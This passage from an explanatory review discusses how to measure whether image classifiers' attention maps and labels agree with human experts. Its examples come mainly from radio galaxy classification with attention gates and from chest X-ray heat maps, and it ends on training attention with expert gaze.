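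Xu and colleagues also used a stricter measure called misclassification agreement, which is how often two classifiers choose the same wrong class when both are wrong. This can distinguish classifiers that only fail on the same images from those that also give the same wrong answers. On low-contrast images, people often failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. The measure adds nothing when there are only two classes, but it could be useful with hybrids or a longer list of diagnoses.

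### Agreement among experts as the benchmark

All these scores need to be compared with how much people agree with each other. On the images with mixed shapes and textures, two people reached a κ of only 0.33, on a scale that runs to 1. Xu and colleagues therefore divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same kind of image. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as much as they agree with each other.

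If two astronomers agree on 85% of a set of galaxies, a network that agrees with one of them on 85% matches that astronomer as well as the other does. A network that agrees on 95% may have learned that astronomer's personal habits from the training labels, in which case it would match that person better than it matches other astronomers.

The comparison has to treat the network and the experts in the same way, but scoring both against a consensus label can easily favor the experts. Suppose three experts each have an 80% chance of choosing the right one of two classes, independently of one another, and the consensus is their majority vote. Each expert agrees with the consensus on 84% of cases, but a network with the same skill agrees with it on only 74%, because each expert's own vote helped to decide the consensus. A fair test compares the network with one expert at a time, or scores each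 expert against a consensus of the others.

Even a fair consensus discards information, because it records a vote of five to three in the same way as a unanimous one. A soft label keeps the split by recording the share of annotators who chose each class. If six of eight astronomers call a galaxy an FRII and two call it an FRI, its soft label is 0.75 and 0.25. Researchers can compare this directly with the numbers that a network's softmax layer produces, often by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

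D = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

The sum runs over the classes, q is the experts' share for a class, and p is the network's output for it. D is 0 when the two match exactly and grows as they differ more. For the galaxy above, a network that outputs 0.88 for FRII and 0.12 for FRI gets a D of 0.06, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.60. Both have the same accuracy on this galaxy, since both choose FRII. The second network's D is higher because it is nearly certain of FRII when a quarter of the experts chose FRI.

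Soft labels need a fair number of annotators. If astronomers as a whole were split 75 to 25 over a galaxy, a panel of eight would vote exactly six to two only 31% of the time. A split can also come from a careless annotator rather than an ambiguous image, and the label doesn't show which. MiraBest's flags can't replace vote shares, because "uncertain" doesn't indicate which other class was plausible or how strong the case for it was.

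### Comparing a map with a region

A network can choose the same class as an expert but use a different part of the image. To measure whether the regions also match, researchers need a record of the regions the experts used as well as the network's map. Some ask experts to outline the evidence or click on its most representative point. Others use an eye tracker to record fixations, the places where a person's gaze pauses.

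Outlines and gaze can differ even for the same expert. A radiologist who finds fluid at the base of one lung outlines the fluid, but often also looks at the other lung for comparison. A map that highlights only the fluid would match the outline better than the gaze.

The standard measure for outlines is intersection over union, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. Schlemper and colleagues used it for boxes in ultrasound scans. If an expert outlines 100 pixels and the attention map highlights 150, with 50 in common, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. An attention map contains weights rather than an outline, so someone must first choose a threshold above which a location counts as highlighted, and that choice can change the score a lot.

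The measure also penalizes the same position error more when the target is small. If the expert's region is a square 40 pixels wide and the map highlights a square of the same size shifted three pixels horizontally and three vertically, the score is 0.75. With squares 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.32.

Hit rate is more lenient. It counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside the expert's outline, so it needs no threshold and depends less on the exact boundary. But even a nearly flat map has a highest point, so a hit may reflect a very small difference in the map's values. Hit rate also ignores the rest of the map. For example, a map of an FRII could score a hit by highlighting one hotspot and missing the other.

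Gaze needs other measures because fixations are points scattered over the image. The fixations can be blurred into a smooth map, which is then correlated with the attention map. The correlation is 1 if the two maps rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Another option is to rescale both maps so that each adds up to 1 and compute the KL divergence, summing over locations instead of classes. This penalises an attention map most for having almost no weight where people looked. Range normalisation always produces at least one zero, and a zero where people looked makes the divergence infinite, so programs usually add a tiny constant first.

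Normalised scanpath saliency uses the fixations directly. It standardises the map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averages the values at the places where people looked. A map with three rows and three columns, one cell of brightness 1 and eight of 0, shows how this works:

- The mean is 1/9, or 0.111, and the standard deviation is 0.314.
- A look at the bright cell scores (1 − 0.111) ÷ 0.314 = 2.83.
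- A look at any other cell scores (0 − 0.111) ÷ 0.314 = −0.35.

Two looks at the bright cell and one elsewhere give a score of 1.77. Looks spread evenly over all nine cells give a score of 0, so a positive score means the map's values are higher than average where people looked.

The maximum score depends on the number of cells in the grid. If only one of n cells is bright, a look at that cell scores √(n − 1), which is 2.83 for nine cells but 37 for the 1,369 cells of gate 1 in the radio galaxy network. Scores are therefore hard to compare between maps that have different grids or are more or less concentrated.

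Standardising also removes the effect of range normalisation, so the saliency score and the correlation are the same with or without it. Neither measures how widely a gate's raw scores varied.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used five measures to compare maps from several networks with records of where people looked in photographs. The last column below gives the scores for ResNet-50 before any training on human gaze.

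| Measure | No relationship | Perfect match | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | 0 | Depends on the map | 0.49 |
| AUC: how often a place people looked at outranks another place | 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Similarity: the overlap of two maps that each add up to 1 | Depends on the maps | 1 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | No fixed value | 0 | 0.90 |

All five numbers describe the same maps, but quoting only the AUC of 0.74 would give a more favorable impression of the network than quoting only the correlation of 0.39.

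### Controls for region agreement

A region score means little unless it is compared, first of all, with how well two experts agree. Researchers can blur one expert's fixations into a map and score it against the other's, or compute the overlap of the two experts' outlines. If two radiologists' outlines overlap by 0.5, a network that overlaps with either of them by 0.5 agrees with that radiologist as well as the two agree with each other.

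The second control is a fixed blob in the centre of every image. People tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows, and photographers tend to put the subject there. The central bias is especially strong in radio galaxy images, because the program that cuts them from a survey centres each one on its source. If a galaxy fills a central circle 60 pixels across, a central disc 80 pixels across overlaps with it with an intersection over union of 0.56. The disc involves no network and does not distinguish an FRI from an FRII or an empty patch of sky. Any attention map that favours the centre will therefore seem expert-like, so its score has to be compared with the disc's.

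A third control scores each attention map against the experts' map for a different image. This accounts for any viewing habit that experts repeat across images, even one that a central blob would miss, such as radiologists' tendency to inspect both lungs. If the score is barely lower than it was with the matching image, the attention map reflects where experts look in general and very little about the particular image.

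Shuffling the experts' maps among galaxies should work well for radio galaxies because their jets point in all directions. An expert's map for an FRII with lobes to the north and south will not fit an FRII with lobes to the east and west. Shuffling only within a class would make the test stricter, since a network could otherwise raise its score by highlighting the centre of every FRI and a ring around the centre of every FRII.

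The comparison with another expert and the shuffled comparison can be combined in a formula like kappa's:

(map's score − shuffled score) ÷ (second expert's score − shuffled score)

For instance, an attention map might have a saliency score of 1.5 on the right images and 1.3 on shuffled ones, while a second expert's map scores 2.3. The result is (1.5 − 1.3) / (2.3 − 1.3) = 0.2. Most of the apparent agreement would come from general habits, and the map's image-specific agreement would be a fifth of the second expert's.

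None of these controls can show that the network used the region its map highlights, which requires tests of faithfulness.

### Radiologists' outlines and networks' heat maps

One of the more careful comparisons with a human benchmark used chest X-rays. Researchers trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection, using only labels for whole images, and tested them on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently, so the researchers could score both the networks and these three radiologists against the reference.

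The networks had no attention gates. Their heat maps came from seven methods that estimate, after training, which parts of an image affected the output. Grad-CAM, which adds up a network's coarse feature maps, weighted by how much each affects the score for a class, did best overall. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 24% below the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. The heat maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

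A network can classify images well even when its heat maps often miss the relevant region, as the results for support devices such as pacemakers and tubes show. The network ranked an image with a device above one without about 97% of the time. But the highest point of its heat map fell on the device in only 36% of cases, compared with over 90% for the points radiologists chose.

The radiologists' own overlap with the reference was also imperfect, averaging at most 0.72, for enlarged hearts. On two findings, the heat maps overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists did. For one of these, consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), the heat maps' overlap was more than double the radiologists'. But the heat maps did not significantly beat the radiologists' hit rate on any finding. This is probably because radiologists agree fairly well on where a finding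 like consolidation is but draw its vague edges very differently. Without the second group of radiologists for comparison, low overlap would have seemed to come only from the network's errors.

Part of the gap may come from the heat maps. Grad-CAM's maps were only 14 cells wide and were stretched to fit X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 140 pixels wide. Such a map cannot follow the outline of a thin tube, even if the network used the right pixels. The researchers could not tell whether the networks had used the wrong parts of the X-rays, or had used the right parts and the heat-map methods had misreported them. They also left open how much a finding's usual position raises the score. An enlarged heart is in roughly the same place in every patient, so a heat map taken from a different patient might still score well.

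Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, got a much more favourable result with a different measure. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to separate healthy from abnormal images in collections of 18,000 chest X-rays and 10,000 mammograms. They thresholded each network's map at 0.5 to make a black-and-white mask, then compared the mask with radiologists' annotations pixel by pixel.

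| Images | Network | Accuracy | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 77.4% | 94.7% |
| Mammograms | ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Mammograms | Vision transformer | 95.5% | 97.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that transformers attend to the right places more than convolutional networks do. But their measure counts a pixel as agreement if the model's mask and the expert's mask both include it or both leave it out. Most of an X-ray is outside any annotation, so most of the agreement can come from background that neither mask includes.

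A blank map can score high on pixel-by-pixel agreement. The reported accuracy figures imply that about two-thirds of the chest X-rays in the test set were healthy. These have nothing to annotate, so a blank map agrees with the radiologists on every pixel. If annotations covered 10% of each abnormal image, the blank map would agree on 90% of the pixels there and average about 97% over the whole test set. It would score higher than both networks, even though its intersection over union would be 0 on every abnormal image.

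The transformer may therefore have scored higher only because its masks marked fewer pixels. Differences in how the two networks' maps were made and what images they learned from could also have affected the agreement. ResNet-50's map came from covering parts of the image and recording how the output changed, while the transformer's came from combining the attention weights of its layers. ResNet-50 used filters learned from everyday photographs, whereas the transformer was trained on medical images from the same collections. The comparison also has no score for one radiologist against another, so we cannot tell whether 94.7% is close to what an expert would achieve.

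### Recorded gaze

In a newer comparison, *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) used radiologists' eye movements and included the agreement between radiologists. They analysed recordings of five radiologists who each examined the same 41 chest X-rays. They also tested GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' gaze that writes a report and predicts where a radiologist would look for each finding.

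The radiologists' agreement depended heavily on the measure. When Lee and colleagues compared the paths of the radiologists' gaze, the correlation between radiologists averaged 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. They also reduced each radiologist's gaze to a few smooth blobs and compared the resulting maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of identical shape. The average similarity between radiologists was above 0.9, and the closest pair reached 0.94. GazeX scored 0.89 against each radiologist in that pair.

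Smoothing accounts for some of the difference, because broad blobs overlap even when their centres don't coincide. Two identical round blobs have a cosine similarity of 0.94 when their centres are half a standard deviation apart, and 0.78 when they are one standard deviation apart. Comparing paths also captures the order in which the radiologists looked at things, which the blobs leave out.

The radiologists also spent most of their time looking at the middle of the image, where the heart and much of the lungs are. When Lee and colleagues divided the X-rays into a grid of 16 squares, they found that radiologists looked longest at the four central squares. A fixed central blob would probably resemble every radiologist's map to some extent, as would a map made for another patient. Without scores for those two controls, we can't tell how much of GazeX's 0.89 depends on the particular X-ray.

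## What attention gates did for radio galaxy classification

Bowles and colleagues claimed, based on test scores, that their gated network classifies radio galaxies about as well as earlier networks while using fewer than half as many parameters. They also claimed that its attention maps align with the places an expert would look, which they judged by eye from a set of pictures.

### Data and training

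The team used two datasets of images from the FIRST survey. FR-DEEP contains 264 FRIs and 336 FRIIs, all marked as confidently classified in the original catalogues. The other is MiraBest without its 34 hybrids. The team trained most networks on all of this second dataset and one on only its confidently classified sources.

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-DEEP | 440 | 110 | 50 |
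| MiraBest, confident sources | 583 | 146 | 104 |
| MiraBest, all sources | 855 | 213 | 153 |

Training ran for 100 rounds, and the team kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the validation images. For the main network, that version came from round 26.

Before training, a program set every pixel fainter than three times the local noise to zero. Bowles and colleagues acknowledge that this can erase faint, spread-out emission along with the noise, which matters because an FRI fades gradually towards its edges. They also estimate that a MiraBest image contains 1.4 sources on average, so many images include another source unrelated to the label.

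A galaxy's class doesn't depend on its orientation in the image, but an ordinary convolutional network has to learn this from examples. In each training round, the team therefore gave each network 72 altered versions of the training set, with every image rotated by a random angle, shifted by up to two pixels and rescaled by up to 10%. Over 100 rounds, that made 7,200 versions of each galaxy. These versions teach the network to disregard orientation, but they add no new galaxies or expert judgements. The team also scored each network on 360 altered versions of the test set to average out the effects of orientation, but the score still depends on only 153 galaxies.

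### Agreement with the labels

On FR-DEEP, the gated network agreed with the experts on 88% of the test galaxies, compared with 89% for a conventional network from 2019. The gated network has about 101,000 parameters and the older one has 250,000. On MiraBest, the gated network reached 92% agreement when the team trained and tested it on sources the experts had classified confidently, and 84% on all sources.

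The gated network has fewer parameters than the older one because it leaves out the large final layers, which held 94% of the older network's parameters. The team also trained a version without gates, in which a single layer classifies the coarsest features directly. Based on its layer sizes, that version should have about 96,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the gated network, so the gates themselves did not reduce the count.

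Bowles and colleagues expected the drop from 92% to 84% because experts find the uncertain sources harder to classify and some of their labels may be wrong. If the network trained on all the sources also matched 92% of the confident labels, it must have matched only about two-thirds of the uncertain ones.

It recognised 93% of the FRIIs but only 75% of the FRIs, misclassifying about 18 of the 74 FRIs as FRIIs and about six FRIIs as FRIs. Bowles and colleagues attribute this to the slight excess of FRIIs in the training data. The uncertain sources are a more likely cause, because the confident sources have almost the same excess and the network trained on them recognised 95% of FRIs and 94% of FRIIs.

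The team then varied the design. All the networks in this table use fine-tuned aggregation, except the one without gates, which has nothing to aggregate.

| Gates | Normalisation | Accuracy on all MiraBest sources |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Softmax | 87% |
| 3 | Sigmoid | 87% |
| 3 | Range | 84% or 85% |
| 3 | Standardisation | 66% |
| 2 | Range | 87% |
| 1 | Range | 85% |
| 0 | None | 86% |

(The paper gives both figures for the design with three gates and range normalisation.)

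Most of these differences are too small to mean anything. If a network would be right on 85% of all such galaxies, the standard error of its score on a random sample of 153 is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 153) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. Roughly one sample in twenty would give a score more than 6 points too high or too low. Only standardisation, at 66%, clearly differs from the rest.

Comparing two networks on the same galaxies removes some of this noise, because both are tested on the same hard cases, but a difference of a few galaxies could still be due to chance. A network with 87% accuracy gets about four more galaxies right than one with 84%. Suppose the two networks disagree on 14 galaxies, with the better one right on nine and the other on five. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 42% of the time. Training also adds noise, and the paper doesn't report the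 spread over repeated runs for the gated networks.

The gates therefore did not measurably change agreement with the expert labels. Bowles and colleagues claim only that the network performs on a par with earlier ones, which fits the results. The gates could still have a small benefit, but reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would require a test set of about 5,100 labelled galaxies, four times as many as MiraBest contains.

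### What the maps look like

Bowles and colleagues illustrated the maps with one clear example of each class. The FRI's map is brightest around the central source, with a second bright area near an unrelated source at the lower right. The FRII's map is brightest in the area around the galaxy where its lobes lie. In both maps, the highlighted area lies more around the galaxy than on it, with a dark patch in the shape of the source through the middle.

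Averaged over the three gates, the attention map peaks at 0.98 for the FRI and 0.74 for the FRII. Each gate's map has a maximum of 1, so the average is close to 1 only if all three gates peak in nearly the same place. The FRII's lower peak therefore shows that the gates peaked in different places, not that the network gave it less attention.

At the start of training, the maps showed no clear selection. By round 8 the FRI's map was centred on the source, and it later shifted towards the surroundings. The FRII's map gave more weight to an area above the lobes in early rounds, but was much more symmetrical by round 26.

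The team also averaged the maps over the whole test set, after rotating the images at random. The average for FRIs is a smooth central blob, while the average for FRIIs is more like a ring, which seems to come mainly from the second gate. Bowles and colleagues argue that this matches how people classify galaxies, judging FRIs by their bright centres and FRIIs by their lobes.

The ring is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging randomly rotated maps turns any off-centre highlight into a ring. Maps that always highlighted one spot 40 pixels from the centre would average to a ring with a radius of 40 pixels, whether the spot lay on a lobe or in the blank sky beside it. The average shows how far from the centre the highlighted places tend to be, but not what was there. The images show the same difference when averaged by class, with FRIs brighter in the centre and FRIIs brighter in a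 ring around it, so a gate that followed the bright emission could produce the same two patterns.

The maps of misclassified galaxies are somewhat more informative. Their averages were less distinct, and the differences between them matched the network's chosen class better than the labelled class. This suggests that the maps are somewhat related to the network's answers, although a map could vary with the answer without showing what caused it.

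Networks with sigmoid normalisation produced very different attention maps. For individual galaxies, the maps highlighted areas that did not match anything an observer could recognise. Averaged over the test set, they mostly highlighted the empty space around the sources and barely differed between the two classes. These networks still agreed with the experts on 87% of galaxies.

The gate's mathematics allows this. A feature map need not be zero where the sky is blank, because each filter adds a learned constant. The sum over the blank area can therefore depend on how much of the frame the galaxy leaves empty, which gives the network information about the galaxy's size and shape. A dim area on a sigmoid map may also contribute a good deal, since a location with a weight of 0.3 still passes on its features at 30% strength. Either effect could explain the good scores, but the paper does not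 test them.

### Whether the maps match the experts

Bowles and colleagues chose range normalisation, fine-tuned aggregation and three attention gates because these made the attention maps easier to read. Softmax maps were too sparse to help, and networks with one or two gates had more diffuse maps. They recommend that designers consider both a network's accuracy and how well users can relate to its maps.

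The team trained networks with all 16 combinations of normalisation and aggregation, and selected the main design partly because its maps looked right. The most expert-like of 16 designs would probably look fairly good even if training had no tendency to produce expert-like maps, so the whole set is fairer evidence. Only the range-normalised networks and some of those with standardisation concentrated on the central region. The sigmoid networks favoured blank sky, although their accuracy was similar to that of the range-normalised ones. Learning the experts' labels was evidently not enough to make a network's maps resemble the experts' view of a galaxy.

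No astronomer marked the evidence for a classification or wore an eye tracker, so the team had no record of experts' attention to compare with the model's, and the paper contains no overlap score. The team inferred where an expert would look from the definitions of the two classes, but experts may look elsewhere. When Walls and colleagues asked astronomers to relabel MiraBest, they placed an infrared image beside each radio image to help the astronomers find the host galaxy and rule out unrelated sources. An astronomer would probably spend some time on those two tasks, which are not part of the written definitions.

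The study also did not control for the centring of the images. A stronger test would fix the design first, then compare its maps with marks made by astronomers who had not seen the maps. It would also include the central-disc and shuffled-map controls.

Bowles and colleagues argue that readable attention maps are useful in practice even if they don't match experts exactly, because users can see which areas received high weight and look for faults in the network or the data. For example, the main network misclassified eight test galaxies in at least 95% of their rotated and shifted versions. In one of these cases, the highlighted source may not have been the centre of the labelled galaxy, and the researchers suggest training with larger shifts to help the network handle off-centre sources. They also propose using such cases to find unusual galaxies that deserve further study.

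Choosing range normalisation over softmax didn't clearly reduce accuracy in these results, so it is reasonable to prefer readable maps as long as they are also faithful. An unfaithful map could do more harm if it is readable, because users would be more likely to trust it. The paper didn't test whether the maps helped astronomers find errors faster or make better decisions.

### Building in rotation and reflection

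In a follow-up, Bowles and colleagues designed the network to treat a galaxy the same way whatever its orientation. They constrained the filters so that each pattern comes in a set of rotated copies, and in some versions mirrored copies too. When the image turns by one of the built-in angles, the feature maps and attention map turn with it. The network no longer has to learn separately that a lobe pointing north and a lobe pointing east are the same kind of thing.

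| Network | Accuracy | FRIs recognised | FRIIs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates, no built-in symmetry | 82.9% | 81% | 85% |
| Gates, no built-in symmetry | 83.8% | 76% | 92% |
| Gates, 4 rotations | 83.0% | 88% | 78% |
| Gates, 8 rotations | 82.6% | 83% | 82% |
| Gates, 16 rotations | 82.8% | 77% | 89% |
| Gates, 4 rotations and reflections | 84.1% | 79% | 89% |
| Gates, 8 rotations and reflections | 84.8% | 76% | 93% |
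| Gates, 16 rotations and reflections | 81.8% | 82% | 82% |

The best of the six symmetric networks beat the ordinary gated network by 1 percentage point, or between one and two galaxies out of 153. The six average 83.2%, slightly below the ordinary gated network's 83.8%, so these accuracies don't support the paper's statement that symmetry improved performance. The paper also says, though, that label noise and the small test set prevent a clear separation between the networks. The symmetric networks needed fewer rounds to fit the data, but each round took longer. Training the best one took 37 hours, compared with 14 for the ordinary gated network.

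The ordinary gated network and the version with four rotations had similar accuracy but made quite different mistakes. The ordinary network missed about 18 FRIs and 7 FRIIs, while the four-rotation version missed about 9 FRIs and 17 FRIIs. An astronomer using them to count FRIs in a survey would get noticeably different totals.

The attention maps changed more clearly than the scores. The symmetric networks produced smoother maps that picked out the brightest points of the lobes and jets better, although these maps also contained faint patterns left by the filters' symmetry. In the ordinary network, the difference between the average maps of the two classes was lopsided, even though the training images had been randomly rotated. The authors point out that an expert would not favour one side of the frame.

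Removing that lopsidedness is an improvement, since a galaxy's orientation on the sky should not affect how the network treats it. But the network's symmetric design largely guarantees a symmetrical average map, even if the network highlights only blank sky. The symmetry is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the same parts of a galaxy as an expert.

Symmetric filters have also worked without gates. They raised accuracy from 94% to 97% in earlier work, according to Lines, Font-Ouer Roset and Scaife (2024) in *E(2)-Equivariant Features in Machine Learning for Morphological Classification of Radio Galaxies*. Lines and colleagues themselves tried replacing learned filters with fixed measurements that don't depend on orientation. One of these keeps only the pixels above a brightness cut-off and, roughly speaking, counts the separate patches that remain. As the cut-off rises, their example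 FRI shrinks to one patch and their FRII to two, which is close to something an astronomer would say about the image. The method needs about a fiftieth of the computing time, but it was less accurate than convolutional networks.

### Ten ways of drawing a heat map

*A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods* (2025) compared ten methods of producing a heat map for a network without gates. Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues trained several networks on 770 MiraBest images of standard FRIs and FRIIs, then applied all ten methods to the most accurate, Xception.

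They preferred Grad-CAM and two variants, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, which weight the coarse feature maps differently. They rated Score-CAM highest, which sets the weights using the network's confidence scores. All three highlighted the centres of FRIs and the outer regions of FRIIs. Simple gradient methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, gave noisy maps. Most of the remaining methods highlighted whole columns of pixels.

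Atemkeng and colleagues made this judgement by looking at the maps for three galaxies of each class, and left numerical measures to future work. They rated a method higher when its maps agreed with what astronomers know about the two classes. This assumes that the network uses the features astronomers use, but the maps are supposed to help people find out whether it does. All ten methods described the same network, so the differences between their maps came from the methods. If Xception had relied partly on background noise, an accurate method would have produced a noisy map and received a low rating. The three preferred methods also start from coarse grids, which makes their maps smooth whatever the network is doing.

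### Higher agreement without gates

Pre-training has raised agreement with MiraBest's labels more clearly than attention gates have. In *Towards building the first multi-purpose foundation model for radio astronomy*, Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a ResNet-18, a standard network design with no attention gates, on about 108,000 unlabelled images from Radio Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort radio sources. They trained it to produce similar features for rotated, cropped or blurred versions of the same image, then fine-tuned it on MiraBest sources with confident labels.

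| Labelled galaxies used | Test error without pre-training | Test error with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 18.75% | 11.83% |
| 145 | 11.92% | 7.79% |
| 291 | 7.02% | 4.90% |
| 583 | 5.10% | 4.33% |
| 729 | 4.81% | 1.92% |

The test set has 104 galaxies, so the bottom row corresponds to an average of two errors with pre-training and five without. The paper's uncertainty of 0.25 on the 1.92% covers only the variation between ten training runs. A different sample of galaxies could easily change the score by more than a percentage point. A gap of three galaxies would not be convincing alone, but the pre-trained network did better with every number of labels, and with 72 labels the gap was about seven galaxies.

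The gated network made about eight errors on confident sources. Part of its disadvantage comes from having fewer training labels, since Bowles and colleagues set aside 146 of their 729 galaxies for validation. When ResNet-18 was trained on the same number of labels, 583, it was 94.9% accurate without pre-training and 95.7% accurate with it. It classified only three or four more galaxies correctly than the gated network, which was 92% accurate. ResNet-18 is also far larger, with about 11 million parameters.

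The gap is wider when the uncertain sources are included. Walls and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained network on MiraBest's original labels, including the uncertain sources and hybrids. Its classifications matched 98% of the confident labels and 91% of the uncertain ones. For the mix of sources in the gated network's test set, those rates would give about 96% agreement, compared with the gated network's 84%. The two tests used different splits of the data, but the difference is more than three times its sampling error.

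The network's agreement with the labels also depended heavily on which experts supplied them. When Walls and colleagues trained and tested the network on the majority votes from their relabelling, it agreed with 92% of the confident labels and 76% of the uncertain ones. For uncertain sources, agreement was 15 points lower than with the original labels, a far larger difference than that between having three gates and having none. The network had somewhat fewer training images in that run, which may explain part of the drop.

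### Newer networks

Larger networks have not always done better. In *STRADAViT*, DeMarco, Fenech Conti and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a vision transformer on about 591,000 images from three telescopes and a simulation, then fine-tuned it on MiraBest. They compared its score with published results for the same 104 confidently classified test galaxies.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with pre-training | 98.1% |
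| Symmetric filters with pre-training | 97.1% |
| Symmetric filters | 96.6% |
| Attention gates | 92% |
| Vision transformer with pre-training | 84.7% |

The top three scores differ by less than two galaxies, so their order is uncertain. The transformer's low score is harder to attribute to chance, because it varied by only about 1 point over 15 training runs. DeMarco and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief, with only 60 parameter updates, and that the published studies prepared their images and trained their networks differently. The transformer uses self-attention throughout, but this did not give it an advantage here.

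Other class labels lead to similar results. *Morphology of Radio Sources in Representation Space* (2026) notes that astronomers have no universally accepted scheme for classifying radio galaxies. *Optimization of Deep Learning Models for Radio Galaxy Classification* (Denzel, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used six classes from Radio Galaxy Zoo, defined by how many separate components and bright peaks a source has. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 83.4% with basic settings, while a standard vision transformer scored at most 59.5%.

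Denzel and colleagues then improved ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Giving it each image at two brightness scalings raised accuracy to 86.1%, and randomly shifting and rescaling the training images raised it to 88.4%. Adjusting the training procedure and removing noise brought it to 89.7%. Their test set has nearly a thousand images, so the total gain of 6 points is well beyond sampling error. This evidence suggests that preparing the images well can improve agreement with the labels more than the gates did on MiraBest.

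Another approach is to give a network the experts' definition in words. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) prompts models that process both images and text with a description of the two Fanaroff-Riley classes, including where the emission is brightest and whether the lobes end in hotspots. The prompts ask the models to classify a radio image and briefly give a reason. Unlike an attention map, a written reason can name a concept such as a hotspot. However, a model that has just received the definition can repeat it as a plausible reason whether or not it used the hotspots in the image.

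## Training attention on the regions experts use

Bowles and colleagues trained their attention gates on class labels alone, and some of the attention maps highlighted blank sky. A more direct approach is to record which regions experts use and penalise the network during training when its attention map differs from them. The network needs the experts' regions only during training, and afterwards it produces its own maps for new images.

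This method can move a network's maps towards the places people look. The evidence that it improves classification is weaker. In one careful test, random regions often helped as much as human ones.

### From clicks and gaze to a penalty

The first step is to turn the experts' behaviour into a target map, a grid the same size as the network's attention map. For clicks, the value of each cell is the number of clicks in it. For an outline, cells inside it get 1 and the rest get 0. For eye movements, a program picks out the fixations, places a blurred spot at each one, adds up the spots and shrinks the result to the network's grid. Dividing each cell by the total makes the cells add up to 1.

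In *Co-Annotator*, Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026) followed these steps using the gaze of eight retina specialists. Their transformer divides a scan of the eye into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, so each target map has 1,024 values.

The second step adds a term to the loss:

L = L_class + λ × L_region

L_class is the usual classification loss. L_region measures how far the attention map is from the target map, and is often the KL divergence between them. The weight λ sets how much a closer match counts relative to a lower classification loss. When λ is 0, the experts' regions have no effect.

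For example, suppose an image of an FRII is divided into four cells, with hotspots in the first and last, and an astronomer's clicks give the target 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45. The table compares two states the network could reach. In the first, its attention map is flat, with 0.25 in every cell. In the second, its map is 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40, but its class prediction is less confident.

| State of the network | L_class | L_region | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
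|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map, 0.88 for FRII | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Expert-like map, 0.80 for FRII | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Training favours the flat map and the more confident answer when λ is 0.1, but the expert-like map when λ is 1. The two states tie when λ is about 0.29.

If softmax produces the attention weights, the region term has a simple effect on the raw score at each location j:

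∂(λ × L_region)/∂sⱼ = λ × (aⱼ − qⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight and qⱼ is the target. For the flat map, the first cell gives 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, so training raises its score. The second cell gives +0.20, so training lowers its score. Training makes these changes whether or not they help the network classify the galaxy.

Values of λ from different studies are not comparable, because the losses have different scales. Li and colleagues measured the mismatch by cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the target. A flat map over 1,024 patches has a cross-entropy of 6.9, while a classifier undecided between two classes has a loss of 0.69. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best λ for text classification varied greatly with the loss function and the amount of training data. Researchers therefore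 have to search for the best λ, and on a small dataset the search may pick a value that did well by luck.

### Early work with non-experts

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2019), in *Learning what and where to attend*, used an online game called ClickMe to collect nearly half a million maps of the regions people use to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Players marked the parts of a photograph that would help a computer partner recognise the object in it. The players were members of the public, but recognising a dog or a car takes no special training. The team used the maps to supervise an attention module in a convolutional network. The network became more accurate, and the features it used became more like those people use.

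In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to networks without an attention module. They mapped how sensitive the class score was to each pixel, and penalised differences between this map and the one from human players. Unlike a penalty on an attention map, which acts on weights partway through the network, this penalty acts on how the class score responds to the image.

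Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to match human importance maps less well. Their training method improved both accuracy and the match to human maps, so the two goals do not have to conflict.

### Changing the maps without changing the answers

Knights tested whether the regions have to belong to the right image. The study took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and tuned it on 10,000 everyday photographs, each with a map of where people looked. The maps came from non-experts who used a mouse as a stand-in for their gaze. A second copy of the network was trained the same way, but with the maps shuffled so that each photograph had the map for a different one.

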